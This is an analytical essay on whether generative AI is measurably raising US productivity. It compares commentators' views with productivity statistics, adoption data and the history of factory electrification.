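Frey also wrote that productivity had grown by just 0.2 per cent over the year on a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of running people and machines harder. In a busy year, for instance, a factory may produce more per hour because its machines stand idle less often, even though nobody has found a better way to work. That gain will vanish when orders slow down.

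Frey calls this measure labour productivity, but his link leads to the bank's data on total factor productivity, which economists normally adjust in this way. If the 0.2 per cent is total factor productivity, it leaves out capital deepening. It would not then contradict an estimate of 2.7 per cent for labour productivity, because a country can have both during a huge investment boom.

The timing of the pick-up is the biggest problem with crediting it to AI. Syverson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, pointed out in August 2026 that the US acceleration began in mid-2022, before spending on AI was large. ChatGPT came out only that November, so something else must have started the acceleration. AI could have helped to sustain it as the original cause faded, but comparing national totals before and after cannot separate AI's effect from that of the original cause.

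Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports that in October Slok still saw no signs of AI raising productivity growth, and thought it had done nothing for the finances of American companies outside the technology industry. The second claim is weaker evidence against a productivity gain than it sounds. If every law firm can draft contracts in half the time, competition may force them all to cut their fees, and the gain then goes to their clients instead of their profits. Suppliers of AI can also take a share of the gain through their prices.

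Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 US consumers were getting $172 billion a year in benefit from generative AI, beyond what they paid for it. National accounts don't include this benefit, which is equal to a little over half a per cent of US gross domestic product, but it shouldn't count as evidence that AI makes people more productive at work.

### How large an effect to expect

The totals cannot isolate AI's effect, so it helps to start with how much people use it. The Nightly reports figures from a tracker run by Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis and colleagues. In November 2025, 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI at work, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. But only about 13 per cent of working-age adults used it every day, and they used it for only part of the day.

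The number that matters is therefore the share of all working hours in which people use AI. Suppose it rises from 4.1 to 5.7 per cent, roughly the increase that the same tracker recorded between late 2024 and the second half of 2025. Suppose also that each of those hours produces 17 per cent more than it would without AI, which is the average gain that Coupé and Wu found in experiments. If an hour without AI produces 1 unit, average output per hour goes from

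$$1 + 0.041 \times 0.17 = 1.00697 \quad\text{to}\quad 1 + 0.057 \times 0.17 = 1.00969$$

This is a rise of about 0.27 per cent, or roughly a fifth of the 1.3 points by which Brynjolfsson's estimate exceeds the old average. With Coupé and Wu's lower figure of 7.4 per cent, it is only 0.12 per cent. For AI to account for all 1.3 points in this way, every assisted hour would have to produce over 80 per cent more. Batten's reading of the US industry data also suggests that AI's contribution is small.

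The calculation assumes that an hour with AI is worth as much as any other hour, that all the extra output gets finished and sold, and that nobody else has to spend time checking or fixing it. The bottlenecks in software suggest that the last two assumptions are too optimistic. The calculation also leaves out investment in data centres.

If the estimate is too low, the most likely reason is that it assumes AI helps no more per hour at the end of the period than at the beginning. Tools have improved quickly, and better tools raise the output of existing users as well as new ones. If the gain per assisted hour rose from 17 to 30 per cent while the share of assisted hours rose as before, national output per hour would increase by about 1 per cent, nearly four times the original estimate. No one has measured a rise like that across the whole workforce. But a substantial improvement in what each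 user gets out of AI would produce an effect that would be hard to miss in the national statistics, even without an enormous increase in the number of users.

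## The comparison with electricity and the pace he expects

In his June 2026 column for the Financial Times, Burn-Murdoch looked to history to explain why developers' large gains in coding lead to much smaller gains in finished software. Demirer and his colleagues thought the most likely reason was that companies and markets are not yet set up to benefit from what AI can do. Burn-Murdoch found support for this in factories' switch from steam to electricity in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. He wrote that factories gained little when they replaced a giant steam engine with a giant electric motor and left everything else as it was. The boom came decades later, when engineers gave each workstation its own small motor.

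### From one engine to many motors

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) describes the system the engineers were replacing. A steam-powered factory usually had one engine, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried power down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

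Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Most early users replaced the steam engine with a motor, and in some textile mills a single large motor drove more than a thousand looms. From the 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving was about 1 per cent of those costs at most.

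Giving every machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive, had much larger benefits. With no shafts overhead, a manufacturer could arrange the machines in the order the work required, move them when the work changed, and run cranes above them. At a meeting in 1901, an engineering professor summarised reports from manufacturers who were getting 20 to 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, so they deserve the same caution as self-reported gains from AI. Even if the estimates were accurate, the gains could hardly have affected the national figures, because electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power for factory machinery in 1899, and a 30 per cent gain on 5 per cent of production raises the total by only 1.5 per cent.

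*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the boom to the 1920s. The table uses its figure for electricity's share in 1919 and Devine's data for everything else.

| Year | Electric share of power for US factory machinery | Growth in manufacturing output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1899 | under 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
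| 1919 | just over 50% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

Electricity's share doubled in the ten years to 1919 while productivity growth slowed slightly, so Burn-Murdoch's outline of the history is right. But a few manufacturers were already using unit drive before 1900, so the delay didn't happen because nobody had thought of it. David and Wright attribute the delay to the old factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them was not profitable. That changed when electricity became much cheaper after about 1914 and good conditions for investment in the 1920s encouraged firms to build new plants.

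Labour also became expensive. European immigration averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws cut it off. After 1920, industrial wages relative to general prices were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright therefore attribute the boom to two largely independent developments, electrification and the rise in labour costs. Firms reorganised when cheap power and expensive labour made it worthwhile, and might otherwise have waited much longer.

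Burn-Murdoch also writes that the real jumps in productivity came from "new companies and processes", not from incumbents that added new technology to their existing ways of working. For electricity, the evidence is stronger on new processes than on new companies, because incumbents could also do very well if they were willing to rearrange the factory. Devine's examples of enthusiasts for electric drive include the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, an established manufacturer, who said he would have installed it even if it had needed several times as much power. Another example is the US Government Printing Office, which used electric drive to fit in forty more presses without enlarging its building.

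### Companies built around AI

Burn-Murdoch writes that established software and professional firms are making only modest gains today, while usage, revenue and productivity "explode" at Anthropic and OpenAI, which are built around AI and use it to write and review their products. He calls this "perhaps early evidence of the same dynamic playing out here, only much faster".

The part about established firms now has better support than it did in June. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million records of coding, task tracking and meetings at 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of the code. Chen and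 Stratton thus observed inside companies the kind of bottleneck that the GitHub study had only inferred.

The part about Anthropic and OpenAI is weaker, because an AI supplier's revenue is a cost to its customers. If a translation bureau starts spending £2,000 a month on AI and produces as many translations as before, the supplier's revenue has grown but the bureau's productivity has not. Customers who keep paying presumably think AI is worth the money, but that is closer to a self-reported gain than to a measured one.

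If OpenAI's revenue stayed flat for two months, it would be silly to conclude that its customers had stopped becoming more productive. By the same reasoning, rapid revenue growth doesn't prove that they are becoming more productive.

Burn-Murdoch gives no productivity figure for the two companies in the text of his column. Revenue per employee is probably very high at both, but much of it must come from heavy demand for their models and the enormous computing capacity behind each employee, so it is hard to tell how much comes from having AI write the code. He also compares two of the most successful companies built around AI with ordinary incumbents, which leaves out the AI start-ups that failed.

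Electrification also had a supplier that used its own product well. Devine thinks the first large-scale use of group drive was probably at General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors were driving machinery by 1892. General Electric sold electrical equipment, and Devine has little doubt that its salesmen made good use of the example. The works showed where factories were heading, but the national boom was still more than 25 years away. Anthropic and OpenAI may likewise be early evidence of the direction of change, as Burn-Murdoch suggests, but they are much weaker evidence that it will be fast.

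When the boom came, it was broad and mostly among companies that used electricity. David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. The recent American pick-up looks narrower so far. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City analysis which found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the gains. A law firm or insurer that built itself around AI and outperformed its rivals would resemble the factories of the 1920s more closely than a successful AI supplier does.

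### Indirect effects on jobs

Burn-Murdoch had already argued in April, in his Financial Times column *What the AI ‘jobpocalypse’ narrative misses*, that a technology's largest effects can be indirect. The column discusses the many reports that predict job losses by listing the tasks AI can do. He considers "Can AI do this task?" a useful first question but "an ambiguous signal", and he uses the history of software and the internet to show what it leaves out.

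The effect of higher productivity on employment depended largely on demand. Suppose a tool lets each worker in an occupation produce 50 per cent more. If customers then buy 80 per cent more, the occupation needs 1.8 ÷ 1.5 = 1.2 times as many workers, an increase of 20 per cent. If they buy only 20 per cent more, it needs 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8 times as many, a fall of 20 per cent. A list of the occupation's tasks would be the same in both cases, so it can't show which to expect. Employment in web development rose because demand for software grew even faster than developers' productivity. Employment in manufacturing fell. Burn-Murdoch cites the economist James Bessen's finding that people in rich countries already have most of the manufactured goods they want, and adds that foreign competition also reduced employment.

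Rules can also protect jobs. Burn-Murdoch writes that AI systems now often outperform radiologists, but regulation and insurance effectively prohibit fully automated radiology, and employment in diagnostic imaging is still rising. He thinks radiology may be a useful comparison for lawyers.

Other occupations changed because of changes elsewhere. Shop work declined because customers moved to websites, and the same move created jobs in warehouses and delivery. Newspapers lost much of their advertising to the internet. Bank teller jobs survived the cash machine, which did one of the tellers' main tasks, but declined when smartphones made it unnecessary to visit a branch. A forecaster in 1995 who asked only whether computers could report the news or serve customers in a shop would have thought newspapers and shops were safe.

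Burn-Murdoch's examples are good evidence that exposure alone predicts employment badly. But he chose them with hindsight, and they do not provide a better way to forecast. It is much easier to name a demand effect or a regulation that might save a particular job than to know in advance which one will matter most. His one tentative prediction is that AI may threaten lower-paid colleagues more than highly paid professionals, if it lets the professionals automate work they used to delegate. The payroll data on young workers in exposed occupations fit this reasonably well, because juniors do a lot of that work.

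### How long a boom might last

On 7 June, in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, the economist Krugman (2026) named Burn-Murdoch and the writer Azeem Azhar among the "smart observers" who had relied heavily on the comparison with electrification. He thought it was a good comparison because it had helped economists understand and predict the delayed benefits of computers. But he wanted people to give equal weight to the boom after the Second World War and the computer boom of the 1990s and 2000s.

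Krugman thinks the post-war boom matters because radical new technologies did not drive it. If productivity can grow quickly without them, a pick-up that coincides with AI may have another cause. But electricity and the post-war boom may not be entirely separate examples. David and Wright think the gains of the 1920s "in many respects launched" the era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s.

The computer boom is the more awkward precedent for Burn-Murdoch because it ended so soon. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, dates it to 1995–2004. In the 2010s, US labour productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent a year, roughly half the rate during the boom. Ten years of growth at 3 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent leaves output per hour about 16 per cent higher. That gain is large and lasting, but a permanent increase in the growth rate would bring much more.

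David and Wright were writing in the middle of that boom. Drawing on the history of electrification, they saw signs that computers would bring a phase of faster productivity growth. They were right, but the boom ended about five years later. Electrification can help explain why the gains from a technology arrive late, but it is little help in predicting how long they will last.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb made work easier and safer, but the gains ended once every workplace had one. If such an invention raises output per hour by 10 per cent over ten years, it adds about one percentage point a year to growth in that time and nothing afterwards. The dynamo, which generates electric current, was a general-purpose technology, so its effect on growth lasted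 longer. The microscope made research more efficient, and an invention that does this can raise growth for as long as research continues to benefit.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope, but warn that economies have always been slow to absorb such technologies. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, had raised the microscope possibility before ChatGPT existed. He argues that the most important part of the Industrial Revolution was a new method of invention, which sped up technological progress in the long run but did not bring rapid productivity growth at first. Burn-Murdoch compares AI only with the dynamo. If AI greatly speeds up research, electrification could be too modest a precedent, and his evidence from offices and software teams would not show this.

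### The time spent checking

Frey doubts that AI will match even the short computer boom. In his May article for Social Europe, he argues that earlier digital tools mostly let people do the same thing faster. Google found the same sources that the library held, and spreadsheets did the same arithmetic. AI produces the writing, code or analysis itself, and its mistakes can look plausible. Someone accountable for the result therefore has to check it, which requires the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this the "verification tax".

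If AI cuts the time a lawyer needs to draft a contract from ten hours to one, and checking the draft takes three, she saves six hours. If she has to reconstruct the reasoning behind every clause and that takes nine hours, she saves nothing. Electrification had no real equivalent of this checking. A factory owner who installed a motor had to rearrange the building, but did not have to check whether each turn of the motor was correct.

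Frey expects mistakes to do more damage when agents make them, because an agent can move money or delete a database before anybody notices. He also worries that firms will hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, and later lack people who can check the work.

He uses METR's 2025 trial to argue that checking can cancel out the benefit of AI, but METR's later results suggest that developers with newer tools do save time. Chen and Stratton's findings on code review support his argument better, but they also support Burn-Murdoch's, because a bottleneck in review looks the same whether it is permanent or lasts only until firms reorganise.

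Burn-Murdoch and Frey disagree mainly over whether AI can also do the checking. Burn-Murdoch's description of Anthropic and OpenAI implies that in software it already does. Software is a favourable case, since a developer can run a program and see whether it passes its tests. Frey's argument is more convincing for law, medicine and regulated finance, where errors can stay hidden for years and a named person has to take responsibility. But he does not think the problem is insoluble. He wants audit trails and clear standards of due diligence, and cites a federal judge in Texas who requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any text drafted by AI. These resemble the organisational changes Burn-Murdoch has in mind, but Frey expects them to come slowly. He was still sceptical in November, when he told Partridge (2026), in *Carl Benedikt Frey*, that new technology, including AI, does not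 necessarily boost productivity.

### How much and how soon

Burn-Murdoch said in June, "I suspect both camps are correct." He agrees with the sceptics that a lot of corporate AI use and spending is inefficient, and with the enthusiasts that the tools are powerful. He thinks the gains measured so far are modest because firms are using the tools within structures and processes that suit them badly. "Those frictions and bottlenecks will only ease over time," he concludes.

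That sentence can mean that the frictions will take time to ease, or that they are bound to ease eventually. Either way, he does not say how large the eventual gain will be or when it will arrive. The 30 per cent in his column is Demirer's estimate for software releases, and the 25 per cent in the May newsletter is a guess about his own work. The nearest he has come to a date is the "year or two" he gave administrative assistants in 2025, which was a forecast about jobs. He does not appear to have published a number or a date for productivity since June.

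"Much faster" could cover a wide range. Electricity's boom began in 1919, 36 years after the first factory motors in 1883. If AI moved twice as fast, counting from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, its boom would begin around 2040. At four times the speed, it would begin in late 2031. Both could fairly be called much faster, so it will be a long time before anyone can show that he was wrong.

Some historical evidence supports expecting a shorter wait. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reports Crafts's finding that steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, more than fifty years after James Watt's first commercial engines. Computers raised productivity sooner than steam had, and Kishtainy expects AI to be quicker than the earlier technologies if the pattern holds. But three technologies are weak evidence of a trend. Aakash Kalyani, an economist at the Federal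 Reserve Bank of St Louis, told Lichtenberg that technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread, and that a lag of only three to five years for AI "would be a huge change".

Kalyani and his colleagues also used an AI model to search about 490,000 transcripts of calls in which executives of listed American firms discussed their results between 2000 and 2025. About 95 per cent of the sentences linking AI to productivity described gains that executives expected, not gains they had already made. If AI were quickly raising productivity at established companies, that share should have been falling as expected gains became actual ones, but it had barely moved since 2023. However, the transcripts stop at the end of 2025, when coding agents were only just coming into wide use.
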